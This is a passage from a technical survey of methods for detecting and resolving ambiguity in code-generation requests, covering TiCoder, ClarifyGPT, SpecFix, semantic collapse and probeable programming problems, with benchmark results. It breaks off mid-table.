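Most of the evidence for TiCoder comes from simulations in which the answers come from the benchmark's hidden reference program. If the program returns the test's expected output, the answer is "pass". If it returns something else, the answer is "fail", and in the second variant its output becomes the correction. If it crashes or never finishes, the answer is "undefined".

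The measure is *pass@1*, the estimated chance that a single generated program passes all the tests of a task. With TiCoder, this is the program it ranks first. The 2024 evaluation used 427 MBPP problems and all 164 HumanEval problems, with four models that are now obsolete. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 candidates was correct.

| Benchmark and model | No questions | 1 answer, pass or fail | 5 answers, pass or fail | 5 answers, with outputs | Any candidate correct |
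|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, text-davinci-003 | 49.2 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MBPP, code-davinci-002 | 48.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| MBPP, CodeGen-6B | 14.9 | 28.6 | 53.7 | 60.1 | 69.6 |
| MBPP, CodeGen2.5-7B | 28.3 | 50.3 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval, text-davinci-003 | 44.1 | 60.7 | 72.8 | 77.4 | 87.8 |
| HumanEval, code-davinci-002 | 30.5 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-6B | 11.4 | 15.3 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 43.6 |
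| HumanEval, CodeGen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 76.2 |

After five answers, the average gain is about 38 percentage points for the variant with outputs and about 33 for the one with only "pass" or "fail". A version of the paper that covers seven models reports a higher average for the variant with outputs, 45.97 points in the abstract and 45.73 in the introduction and results section. The gain varies from 22 to 49 points across individual rows, so the rows are more informative than any of these averages.

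The last column is an upper bound because TiCoder removes and reorders candidates but never repairs them. Even perfect answers can't help if the model didn't write a correct program, which is the main reason CodeGen-6B did so poorly on HumanEval.

The "no questions" column makes the gains look larger than they are. To get varied candidates, the researchers used a setting that makes the model's output more random, which also lowers the quality of a typical program. In the 2022 paper, the least random setting raised code-davinci-002's score without any questions from 48.2% to 61.6% on MBPP, and from 30.5% to 44.0% on HumanEval. With one answer, the scores were 70.7% and 55.3%. These are about 9 and 11 points higher than with the least random setting, while the paper reports gains of 22 and 25 points over the more random one.

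Some of the improvement is possible without a user. CodeT, which generates programs and tests and picks a program by how well the two support each other, reached 63.7% on MBPP and 58.5% on HumanEval. On HumanEval, CodeT beat TiCoder with one user answer, but TiCoder was well ahead after two.

A further experiment compared TiCoder with giving the model tests in advance. GPT-4 solved 67.1% of the MBPP problems from the description alone, 78.3% with one of the benchmark's tests in the prompt, and 80.9% with all of them. With one answer to a TiCoder question, it solved 81.6%. TiCoder can match a prompt containing every test used for grading because it runs the programs and removes those that contradict the answer, whereas including a test in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the program passes it.

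### Fifteen programmers

The user study had 15 participants, six from industry and nine from academia. Each worked on three tasks adapted from MBPP, using a different assistant for each task. The tasks were the underscore function, a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and one that finds the largest product of an increasing run of numbers in a list.

Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with errors. The control assistant showed all five at once. The second assistant first showed two tests to approve or reject, and the third asked for the output of the same two tests. Both then removed the programs that contradicted the answers, which left three or four if the answers were right. The participant had up to 15 minutes to say which program, if any, was correct, and could run the code.

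| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Cognitive load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both variants significantly reduced cognitive load, a combined score from questions about things like effort, stress and mental demand. The differences in time were not significant.

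These results come from few answers. The reported averages fit 6 correct answers out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, and no whole number out of 15 gives 84%, so participants probably didn't use each assistant equally often. Those who answered questions about the tests also had fewer programs left to read, and a guess among three or four is more likely to be right than a guess among five. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the shorter list partly explains the lower cognitive load. A control group given the same short list without the questions would have shown how much the tests themselves contributed.

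The study also provides little evidence about ambiguity, because the researchers wanted participants to know exactly what the program should do. They reworded the underscore task to require "two sequences of lowercase letters joined with a single underscore" and answered any questions about the tasks. The 84% therefore measures how often people recognize the right program when they already know what it should do.

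### When people answer incorrectly

One test in the study involved finding the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], counting from 0. The right answer is 0, and everyone who saw the test with that result approved it. When participants had to supply the result themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3, the first gap inside the list.

The proposed result happened to be correct, so people's approval of it doesn't show that approving tests is more reliable. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that proposed 3. Both tests for the underscore task proposed wrong results, such as True for "Hello_world", and everyone who could approve or reject them rejected them. But that mistake is easy to see because the string starts with a capital letter.

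*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 86 Python programmers judged whether postconditions correctly described functions from HumanEval. Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. Neither experience with Python nor with writing assertions predicted accuracy. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit, and vague ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

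The worst case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect postcondition required keeping duplicates from the first list, so for [1,1,2] and [1,4] the result had to be [1,1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of participants noticed the error. Lahiri uses the same function to illustrate TiCoder, with a test that gives [2,2] as the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. The duplicate is visible in that result, so I expect far more than 10% of people would catch it, but neither study measured this. The 49% error rate is for general conditions and probably overstates the rate for small concrete tests.

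As in the 2010 procedure, a wrong answer does permanent damage. In TiCoder, it removes every candidate that is right on that input. The participant can still notice that none of the remaining programs is correct, but only by reading or testing the code, which is the work the tool is supposed to reduce. Correct answers don't guarantee success either, since two participants who supplied the right outputs for the product task still chose a wrong program from the remaining list.

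### When people have no answer

Some outputs are too hard for a person to work out. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a test about the 100th prime number. A reference program computes it instantly, but a person would need to look it up or write a program. They conclude that users need an option to skip a question.

Another remedy is to choose easier inputs. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes APEL, which had 11 people without programming experience label database queries. They saw a request in English and a small made-up database, and picked the correct output. APEL considers only inputs simple enough for a person to judge, and looks for one whose answer is expected to be most informative.

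An author can also understand a test and have no preference. Someone who asks for the elements that two lists share may not care about duplicates, but answering "pass" or "fail" would impose a rule about them. "Undefined" avoids this because it removes no candidates, but it is meant for invalid inputs, and [1,2,2] is a valid list. An answer such as "either is fine" would record the author's view accurately.

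There is almost no evidence on how people answer such questions. The simulations can't provide any, since a reference program has a definite output for every input on which it runs. The user study can't either, because it told participants what the code should do. It did find that concrete tests helped people understand a description. Participants in the control group struggled to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they came up with their own example, while those who saw tests could point to one. Seeing a concrete test might also help an author form a preference, but the proposed output could influence the choice.

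Nobody seems to have established how many questions are worth interrupting a programmer for, either. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, to see how developer interruptions trade off against errors left in the expected outputs.

### A model in place of the programmer

If people are slow and make mistakes, a language model could answer instead. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2026) do this in *ExPairT-LLM*, a method for choosing one of several generated programs when no user is available. Working out the right output from scratch is hard for a model, so in this method it compares two proposed outputs at a time.

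1. It runs all the candidates on a few inputs and groups those with the same outputs.
2. For every pair of groups, it asks the model which outputs fit the request better. The preferred group gets a point, and the group with the most points wins.
3. It asks the model whether the first program in the winning group is equivalent to each of the others and, if not, for an input on which they differ.
4. It runs both programs on that input. If the outputs really do differ, it splits the group by output and returns to step 2. If no split is found, it returns the first program.

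Suppose the task is to return the length of a string. One candidate program returns the length, one always returns 6, one returns the length minus 1, and one returns the length minus 2. Given "Banana", they return 6, 6, 5 and 4. The model ranks 6 above both 5 and 4, so the first two candidates stay. It then proposes "Apple" as the next input. The two candidates return 5 and 6, and the model picks 5, which leaves only the correct program.

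If the model never makes a mistake and at least one candidate is correct, the method returns a correct program. With $m$ candidates, it needs at most $m(m-1)/2$ questions of each kind.

The guarantees for a fallible model depend on stronger assumptions. Suppose the correct group wins each of its comparisons with probability $p$, comparisons between two wrong groups are coin tosses, and all answers are independent. If $p$ is at least 0.9 and there are at least 25 wrong groups, the correct group comes first with probability at least 0.89. Intuitively, a wrong group wins only about half of its comparisons, so the correct group can lose a few and still come first.

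This protection disappears when there are few groups. With two groups there is only one comparison, so the chance of success is $p$. With three, the correct group has to win both of its comparisons to be certain of first place, which happens 81% of the time if $p$ is 0.9. These small cases matter most here because an ambiguity often leaves only two or three possible outputs.

A similar problem affects the search for differences. Take a group of $n$ programs, $d$ of them incorrect. Let $r$ be the chance that the model finds a distinguishing input for a correct and an incorrect program, and $r'$ the chance for two incorrect ones. The chance of finding at least one such input is

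$$\bigl(1-(1-r)^d\bigr)\frac{n-d}{n}+\bigl(1-(1-r)^{n-d}(1-r')^{d-1}\bigr)\frac{d}{n}.$$

The two terms cover the cases where the first program is correct and where it is incorrect. For one correct and one incorrect program, the formula reduces to $r$. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used OpenAI's o1-mini to answer the questions and measured $r$ on HumanEval at 0.72 for programs by CodeLlama and 0.61 for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. So with only two such programs left, o1-mini would miss the difference roughly a third of the time. It did better at comparing outputs, with $p$ at 0.87 and 0.96.

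The assumption of independence is doubtful. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen argue that it holds because each question is a separate call and the model has no memory between calls. But a model that misunderstands a request will probably misunderstand it the same way each time, much as the separately written programs in the 1986 experiment failed on the same inputs.

With 25 candidates per task, the method chose a correct program for 89% to 94% of HumanEval tasks, depending on which model generated the candidates, and for 79% to 84% of MBPP tasks. On average it beat B4, the best earlier selection method, by 13 points. It needed about 26 questions per task on HumanEval. Replacing the comparisons of outputs with choosing the largest group lowered the HumanEval score by 24.6 points, and removing the search for further differences lowered it by 7.7.

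These percentages are not comparable with TiCoder's, because they leave out tasks where every candidate was correct or none was. They measure how well the method chooses between correct and incorrect programs.

### Why the author still has to choose

On a benchmark, an answer is correct if it matches the reference program. Many of the wrong outputs come from ordinary bugs, such as returning 5 for the length of "Banana", and fit no reasonable interpretation. A model can reject these without knowing anything about the author. Its accuracy on such comparisons is weak evidence of its accuracy when both outputs are reasonable, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen do not report separately.

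When both interpretations are reasonable, a better model can improve accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose that 70% of the people who write "remove duplicates" want to keep one copy of each number and 30% want to remove every number that appears more than once. A model given only those words can't tell the two groups apart. It does best by always choosing the first interpretation, which is wrong for 30% of the people.

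More context can help a model predict what the author wants. If the surrounding code counts the distinct customers who placed an order, keeping one copy is almost certainly right, and a tool could use the model's answer as a default or to avoid an unnecessary question. But if the author hasn't decided yet, there is no preference to infer. The model's answer then predicts what people usually want, and the author can reasonably choose the opposite.

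## Using disagreement among a model's samples to detect ambiguity

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it usually writes a different program each time it receives the same request. Researchers call these programs *samples*, and they are an easy source of candidates. Some tools also use them to decide whether to ask the user a clarifying question. These tools treat a request as ambiguous if its samples behave differently, and as clear if they all behave alike.

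This approach assumes that samples for a clear request will probably return the same outputs even if they look different, while the model will interpret an unclear request in several ways and write programs that behave differently (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *ClarifyGPT*).

The assumption can fail in two ways. Samples can disagree because some have bugs, and the tool then asks an unnecessary question. Or a model can interpret an ambiguous request the same way every time, and the tool then returns a program without asking.

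Other researchers treat the same disagreement as a sign of error. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, let $I$ be the chance that two samples give different outputs on a typical input, and $E$ the chance that one sample is wrong on it. If each input has only one right output, at least one of two disagreeing samples must be wrong, so

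$$I \le 2E.$$

In experiments with 16 models, a model's samples disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where it made errors and agreed on the rest. Disagreement alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is an unclear specification or a bug.

### Turning a disagreement into a question: ClarifyGPT

ClarifyGPT works as follows.

1. A language model writes some test inputs, and the tool produces many more by type-aware mutation.
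2. The model writes several programs, and the tool runs them all on the inputs.
3. If all the outputs match, the tool returns one of the programs and asks nothing.
4. Otherwise it groups the programs by their outputs and picks one at random from each group. The model compares these programs, works out which part of the request led to the difference, and writes questions about it.
5. The tool adds the questions and the user's answers to the request, and the model writes a final program.

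For example, "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify ascending or descending order, and ClarifyGPT asked only about that. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every request, asked five. One was about the programming language, even though the request came with the first line of a Python function.

Mu and colleagues tried ClarifyGPT on 427 MBPP problems. GPT-4's samples disagreed on 140 of them, and the tool asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten programmers answered the questions, three for each problem. GPT-4's pass@1 on the whole benchmark rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer. When a language model simulated the user's answers instead, pass@1 reached 78.7% on MBPP and rose from 78.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval.

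However, both the ten programmers and the simulated user saw the benchmark's tests while they answered. Their answers could therefore pass on information about the expected outputs, which helps even when a request is clear. In the TiCoder experiments, including a single test in the prompt raised GPT-4's MBPP score by about 11 points.

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, ran a version of ClarifyGPT whose simulated user saw only the examples already in the task description. Pass@1 rose by an average of just 0.4 percentage points across three models and two benchmarks. These models were newer and had less room to improve, so this result isn't directly comparable with the original, but much of the original gain seems likely to have come from the tests.

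ClarifyGPT also depended heavily on worked examples in its prompts. GPT-4's average score over four test sets rose from 68.0% to 75.8% with three examples, but only to 68.6% with none.

### Repairing the programs first and the text afterwards: SpecFix

Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, rewrites the request instead of asking about it. They argue that a model is bad at predicting how a change of wording would affect the programs it writes, so SpecFix first works out which behaviour is wanted and then changes the text.

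SpecFix samples 20 programs and groups them by their outputs on generated inputs. It then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, called *semantic entropy*, which is zero when all the programs give the same outputs. It also measures *example consistency*, the share of the examples in the task description that a program gets right, averaged over the programs.

1. If any group gets every example right, SpecFix selects the largest such group and rejects the others.
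2. If no group does, the model repairs a program from the largest group so that it matches the examples.
3. The model receives the selected and rejected programs with their outputs, and changes the text as little as possible so that it fits only the selected behaviour.
4. SpecFix samples 20 programs from the new text and keeps the change if the measures improve. It makes up to three attempts.

One task description included the phrase "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". An example in the description showed that both operations applied to the vowels, but 90% of DeepSeek-V3's samples swapped the case of the consonants only. After SpecFix added "Additionally" between the two operations, every sample was correct.

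Another task asked for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a graph. As with removing duplicates from a list, this can mean keeping one copy of each or none. All 20 samples kept one copy, while the example in the description required removing them all. The entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have classed the text as clear. Only the failed example exposed the error. (The published algorithm accepts a new text only if the entropy falls, which is impossible when it starts at zero, so the tool itself presumably uses a looser rule.)

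SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP. On those tasks, pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points on average, or a third of its earlier value. Over the full benchmarks, it rose by 4.3 points. Descriptions that one model had repaired also raised other models' scores by 9.6% on average, so at least some repairs fixed problems in the text that affected more than one model.

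Most of this gain depended on the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval, the full SpecFix tool improved pass@1 by 6.8%. A version that only increased example consistency improved it by 4.2%, and one that only reduced entropy improved it by 0.9%. The examples act as a small oracle, and without them SpecFix can only favour the interpretation that most samples follow.

Making the samples agree was also much easier than making them correct. GPT-4o changed 120 MBPP descriptions. Averaged over three runs, entropy fell for 103 of these, while the pass rate rose for 31 and fell for 17.

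### When every sample makes the same choice

The graph task shows that samples can agree on a wrong interpretation. Richter and Papadakis set out to measure how often this happens. Their main example is task 294 of MBPP, the request for the maximum of a mixed list. The request has at least three possible interpretations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer.

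| Input | Largest number | Largest integer | Last string in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ["pear", 3, 2, "apple"] | 3 | 3 | pear |
| ["pear", 3, 4.5, "apple"] | 4.5 | 3 | pear |

A list whose largest number is 4.5 and whose largest integer is 3 would distinguish "return the largest number" from "return the largest integer", but ClarifyGPT wouldn't ask which is meant, because none of the sampled programs returns 3.

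Richter and Papadakis call it *semantic collapse* when repeated sampling from a model gives only one behaviour. If $\mathrm{supp}_{\equiv}(d)$ is the set of different behaviours that the model produces for the description $d$, collapse means that

$$|\mathrm{supp}_{\equiv}(d)| = 1.$$

Collapse, where all the samples behave alike, is benign if their shared behaviour is the intended one. If that behaviour is wrong, it is *detrimental semantic collapse*. Telling the two cases apart requires an oracle.

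To detect collapse, the researchers draw one program at a time, run it on a set of test inputs and compare its outputs with the first program's. They stop as soon as two programs differ, and count the task as collapsed if $k$ programs show no difference. In the main experiments, $k$ was 10 and the inputs came from the benchmarks' own tests, so a collapse was detrimental if none of the ten programs passed those tests.

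They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 tasks from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 182 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They also used altered descriptions of the same tasks. MBPP had three altered versions: one with ambiguous wording, one with missing requirements and one with contradictory ones. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench each had one underspecified version. The table gives the percentage of tasks for GPT-4.1-mini.

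| Benchmark and alteration | All agree and are wrong, original text | All agree and are wrong, altered text | All agree, right or wrong, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1 | 23.0 | 50.3 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1 | 32.3 | 56.1 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1 | 49.7 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0 | 11.0 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4 | 31.9 | 53.3 |

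Across the three models, detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks and 23% to 55% of the altered ones. The rate was as low as about 3% on the original HumanEval tasks and ranged from 18% to 32% on the original LiveCodeBench problems.

Samples disagreed more often when the text was worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two samples differed on a random test input was 2.8 times as high on the altered tasks. The assumption behind ClarifyGPT therefore holds on average but is unreliable for any particular request. With ten samples, at least half of the altered MBPP tasks produced no disagreement, whichever model wrote the programs.

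### How questions can raise both the pass rate and the collapse rate

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogues with GPT-4.1-mini. When the samples disagreed, the model wrote a question, and another model that knew the intended behaviour answered it. The answer went into the task description, and the process repeated until all the samples agreed.

On the ambiguous version of MBPP, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. Over the same dialogues, detrimental collapse rose from 23.0% to 37.3% and then to 48.7%.

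Both can happen because a dialogue ends only when the disagreement is gone. At the start, all ten samples agreed on 50.3% of these tasks, so the results for every 100 tasks are roughly as follows.

| Samples | Before any questions | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All agree and are right | 27 | 51 |
| Disagree | 50 | 0 |
| All agree and are wrong | 23 | 49 |

Only the 50 tasks with disagreement led to questions. About 24 of them ended with the right behaviour and about 26 with a wrong one. This is still an improvement, since the starting pass rate of 36.4% implies that about 18% of the samples for those 50 tasks were right, compared with 48% at the end. But before the questions, disagreement flagged the 26 failures, and afterwards they look the same as successes. The other 23 tasks with wrong behaviour never led to a question.

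The final pass rate and the final collapse rate add up to 100% on every benchmark, because each dialogue ends in agreement on either right or wrong behaviour. So the rise in collapse is not evidence that the questions made the programs worse.

Questions based on differences between samples can miss an ambiguity that every sample resolves the same way. Suppose all the samples for MBPP/294 return the largest number of any kind, but for an empty list some return nothing and others stop with an error. The question would be about empty lists. After it is answered, all the samples could agree and still be wrong to include fractions.

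Results on the other benchmarks varied. On HumanEval, the pass rate rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% for the original descriptions. On LiveCodeBench, it rose only from 25.2% to 26.4%, while detrimental collapse rose from 31.9% to 73.6%. Both the ambiguous and incomplete versions of MBPP ended with the same two figures, 51.3% and 48.7%. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the result for incomplete descriptions deserves less weight.

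### What ten agreeing samples can exclude

Suppose that a model produces some other behaviour with probability $q$. As with random test inputs, the chance that $k$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-q)^k$. If ten samples agree, we can exclude at 95% confidence only those values of $q$ for which this chance is below 5%, which means values above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

If a model follows an interpretation one time in twenty, ten samples will include none that follow it about 60% of the time. Even if alternative interpretations together account for a quarter of the model's outputs, ten samples might include none of them.

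To exclude alternatives with a combined probability above $\varepsilon$ at confidence $1-\delta$, one needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

samples, a bound that Richter and Papadakis take from Valentin and colleagues. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 299. The costs in the table are Richter and Papadakis's estimates for running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks.

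| Agreeing samples | Combined probability that alternatives could still have | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | 1% | about $391 |

At 300 samples, this costs about a dollar per task, which is cheap for one important function but expensive as a routine check on every piece of code.

The bound covers only what the model might write. If the model gives a reasonable interpretation zero probability, no number of samples will reveal it.

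The test inputs must also include one on which the samples produce different outputs. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' inputs with 1,000 generated ones, detrimental collapse for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 3% to 14% in relative terms on most of the altered benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench it fell by about half, so the generated inputs must have exposed many differences that the benchmark's own inputs had missed.

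### Misreading, inability and altered texts

Detrimental collapse includes every task on which the samples agree and fail, whatever the reason. The samples may all implement a wrong reading of the request, or they may implement the right reading with a wrong algorithm. The 27 programmers in the 1986 experiment shared faults of the second kind even though their specification was careful.

On LiveCodeBench, the main cause is probably the models' inability to solve the problems, which are hard. Altering the descriptions left detrimental collapse almost unchanged. On MBPP, the change between the original and altered descriptions is a better guide to the effect of the wording. For GPT-4.1-mini, ambiguous wording added about 12 percentage points, missing requirements about 21, and contradictions about 39.

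Another problem is that the hidden tests alone determine which interpretation counts as intended. If a description contains two contradictory requirements, nobody can tell from the text which one the tests follow, so a model that always picks the other one has made a reasonable guess that a competent programmer might also make. The figures for detrimental collapse therefore don't measure how badly these models read. How often the samples agree at all is more relevant to detecting ambiguity, and it doesn't depend on which interpretation is intended.

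Even this figure measures failure only if the altered text has more than one reasonable interpretation, and in such datasets it sometimes doesn't. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 tasks with four ambiguous versions of each description. One version asks for the product of the digits of a positive integer. The original task asked for the product of the odd digits only, so 3526 should give 15 instead of 180. Hardly any reader would guess that from the new text, so a model that always multiplies all the digits hasn't overlooked an ambiguity. Experts validated the altered MBPP descriptions, but any like this one among them would inflate the collapse rate.

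This objection doesn't apply to MBPP/294, because nobody altered it. Richter and Papadakis list it among twelve original MBPP tasks they had identified by hand as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) also gives independent evidence that misreadings survive a check for agreement. Ravuri and Amarasinghe drew 50 samples each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku for every LiveCodeBench problem. Their tool returns a program only if a large enough share of the samples behave alike. This reduced the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to 2%. They inspected the remaining errors by hand and found that all of them came from misread descriptions. A shared misreading can pass the check because it produces the same wrong output many times, which random bugs rarely do.

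The exact rates will soon be out of date, since the three models Richter and Papadakis used are from 2025 and those of late 2026 are far stronger. A stronger model will fail fewer LiveCodeBench problems, which would reduce detrimental collapse there even if the model were no better at revealing ambiguities. The effect on ambiguous texts is less clear, because a stronger model might consider more interpretations or might choose the most common one more consistently.

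### More samples and higher temperature

More samples help. On the original MBPP tasks, detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 52.2% to 32.4% and then 26.4% with the same sample counts. On HumanEval, it was 3.0% with both ten and 25 samples. Valentin and colleagues found that going from ten samples to 50 increased the share of faulty tasks they detected by only eight percentage points.

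Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, takes no extra computation. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3% on MBPP and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Richter and Papadakis made these comparisons on the original descriptions, so the results don't show how much a higher temperature helps with ambiguous ones.

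Drawing more samples can reveal more disagreement without producing the intended interpretation. For Qwen3-32B on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, going from 10 samples to 25 reduced the share of tasks on which all samples agreed from 73.0% to 23.8%, but the share with at least one correct program rose only from 51.2% to 54.8%. Most of the newly revealed differences were therefore between wrong programs. These differences would lead a tool to ask a question, but perhaps not about the point that matters. For the other two models, full agreement fell by only about seven points each.

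### Several models instead of one

Different models might make different choices, so a tool could compare their programs. Orchid provides some evidence on this. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per description and measured how often two programs passed different sets of tests. The table gives the average percentages for the HumanEval tasks.

| Programs compared | Original text | Ambiguous text |
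|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 only | 6.8 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 only | 16.8 | 21.2 |
| All five models together | 30.6 | 36.5 |

Samples from all five models combined conflicted more often on ambiguous texts than samples from any one of the three models in the table, but they also conflicted more often on clear texts. GPT-4's conflict rate doubled when the text was ambiguous, while the combined rate rose by less than a fifth. If a tool asked a question whenever any two of these models disagreed, many of its questions would be about bugs. One of the five, CodeLlama, passed the tests on only about a third of the original HumanEval tasks, so a group of stronger models would probably give fewer false alarms.

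Whether a second model would help with collapse depends on how often it disagrees with the first on tasks where the first model's samples all agree and are wrong. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Richter and Papadakis measured this, so these averages don't settle the question. Ravuri and Amarasinghe combined two models and got a low error rate, which is encouraging. But they also used 100 samples and different problems, so the second model may not be the reason.

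A simpler method is to ask a model directly whether a text is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts, and about half of the texts the models called ambiguous were, which is no better than guessing. On HumanEval tasks with an ambiguous word, Claude 3.5 recognized 97% of the ambiguous texts, but its precision of 50.8% means that it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. Jia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had GPT-4o find and fix ambiguities by itself, as it rewrote 83% of the MBPP descriptions and pass@1 fell by about two points. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

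### Translating requirements into logic

VeriMed, the tool from *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, compares logical formulas instead of programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all five translations of each hemodialysis requirement, using the same 85 variables, such as a flow rate or whether an alarm is on. Let $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ be two translations of a requirement, and let $C$ contain background facts, for example that flow rates are never negative. The solver checks whether either of these formulas can be true:

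$$C \wedge \rho_a \wedge \neg\rho_b, \qquad C \wedge \rho_b \wedge \neg\rho_a.$$

If two translations allow exactly the same situations, they are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns a situation that one allows and the other forbids. For example, one requirement gives a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C. One translation included both ends of the range, another excluded both, and a third excluded 33°C but included 40°C. The solver returned exactly 33°C and 40°C as the temperatures where the translations disagreed. The model then uses such cases to rewrite the requirement, and an engineer reviews the result.

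The solver covers every combination of values, so it finds differences that random testing could easily miss, such as one that exists only at exactly 33°C. But it can compare only the interpretations that the model produces. The five translations came from a single model, and by the bound above, five agreeing samples rule out only alternatives with a combined probability above 45%. If the model always included both ends of the range, VeriMed would report no ambiguity.

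Translation can also hide differences between interpretations. VeriMed's formulas describe only the current state of the machine, so they can't properly distinguish a pump that stops from one that "stops and remains stopped". A requirement that didn't specify which was meant could produce five identical formulas.

The 12 requirements that VeriMed flagged had on average about four different translations out of five. This much disagreement could mean that the wording is very unclear, or only that the model translates these requirements poorly. The study did not compare the flagged requirements with experts' judgements of which were ambiguous. It also did not test whether translation into logic reveals ambiguities that samples of code miss.

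All of these methods depend on an alternative interpretation turning up by chance. Richter and Papadakis suggest sampling methods that encourage more varied programs. A tool can also instruct a model to write two programs that settle one open decision differently.

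## Tasks with sixteen reasonable interpretations

Sampling reveals an alternative interpretation only if the model writes a program that follows it. Some researchers in computing education instead write a vague request and list its possible meanings in advance. They then check which meanings a set of inputs can tell apart and whether a student or a tool arrives at the right one.

### Problems that leave details out on purpose

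In 1978 G. Michael Schneider proposed that some programming assignments should be incomplete, so that students would have to notice the gaps and make a "reasonable decision" about each one. Pawagi and Kumar (2024), in *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests*, turned this into a format that a computer can grade. A *Probeable Problem* consists of an incomplete request and an oracle. The student submits an input, called a probe, and the oracle returns the output of a hidden reference program. Students have to find out what the setter decided instead of making the missing decisions themselves.

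One problem asks for the index of the smallest positive integer in a list but doesn't specify what to return if there is none. In that case, the hidden rule is to return −(n+1) for a list of n numbers. The empty list is a natural first probe, but the oracle returns −1 for it, which is also what many functions return when they find nothing. Testing [0] and [0,−1] tells the two rules apart, because the oracle returns −2 and −3 instead of −1.

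Pawagi and Kumar tried five such problems in a contest with 67 students from university computing clubs, who worked in 26 teams for 90 minutes and could use AI tools. The problems left out 19 details, and the submissions handled 3.88 of them on average. For the index problem, 63% of submissions were right on the empty list, but fewer than a third were right on all lists without a positive integer. Some teams may never have probed the empty list, since an AI tool's code would probably have returned −1 for it anyway.

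In another problem, the program must return the integer that appears least often in a list, and the hidden rule for ties is to return the smallest. On [0,1], 93% of submissions returned the right answer, 0, but on [1,0] only 54% did. Many programs returned whichever tied number came first in the list. In [0,1] the first number is also the smallest, so that input can't distinguish the two rules.

Pawagi and Kumar had the submitted code but no record of the probes, so we can't tell how often a team failed to ask about a detail and how often it asked but generalized wrongly from the answers.

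### How a thousand students probed

In *Probing the Unknown*, Denny, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded the probes. They put three Probeable Problems into the weekly labs of a first-year engineering course with 1,028 students at the University of Auckland. Students could probe without penalty but lost a few marks for each incorrect code submission.

| Request | Example given | What students had to find out | Solved |
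|---|---|---|---|
| Count the integers between a and b | 1, 2, 3 with a = 0 and b = 5 gives 3 | a and b can come in either order, and numbers equal to a or b don't count | 94% |
| Search for the smallest even value | 50, 25, 2, 30, 45 gives 2 | Print the index of every copy, last one first, or an error if there are no even numbers | 87% |
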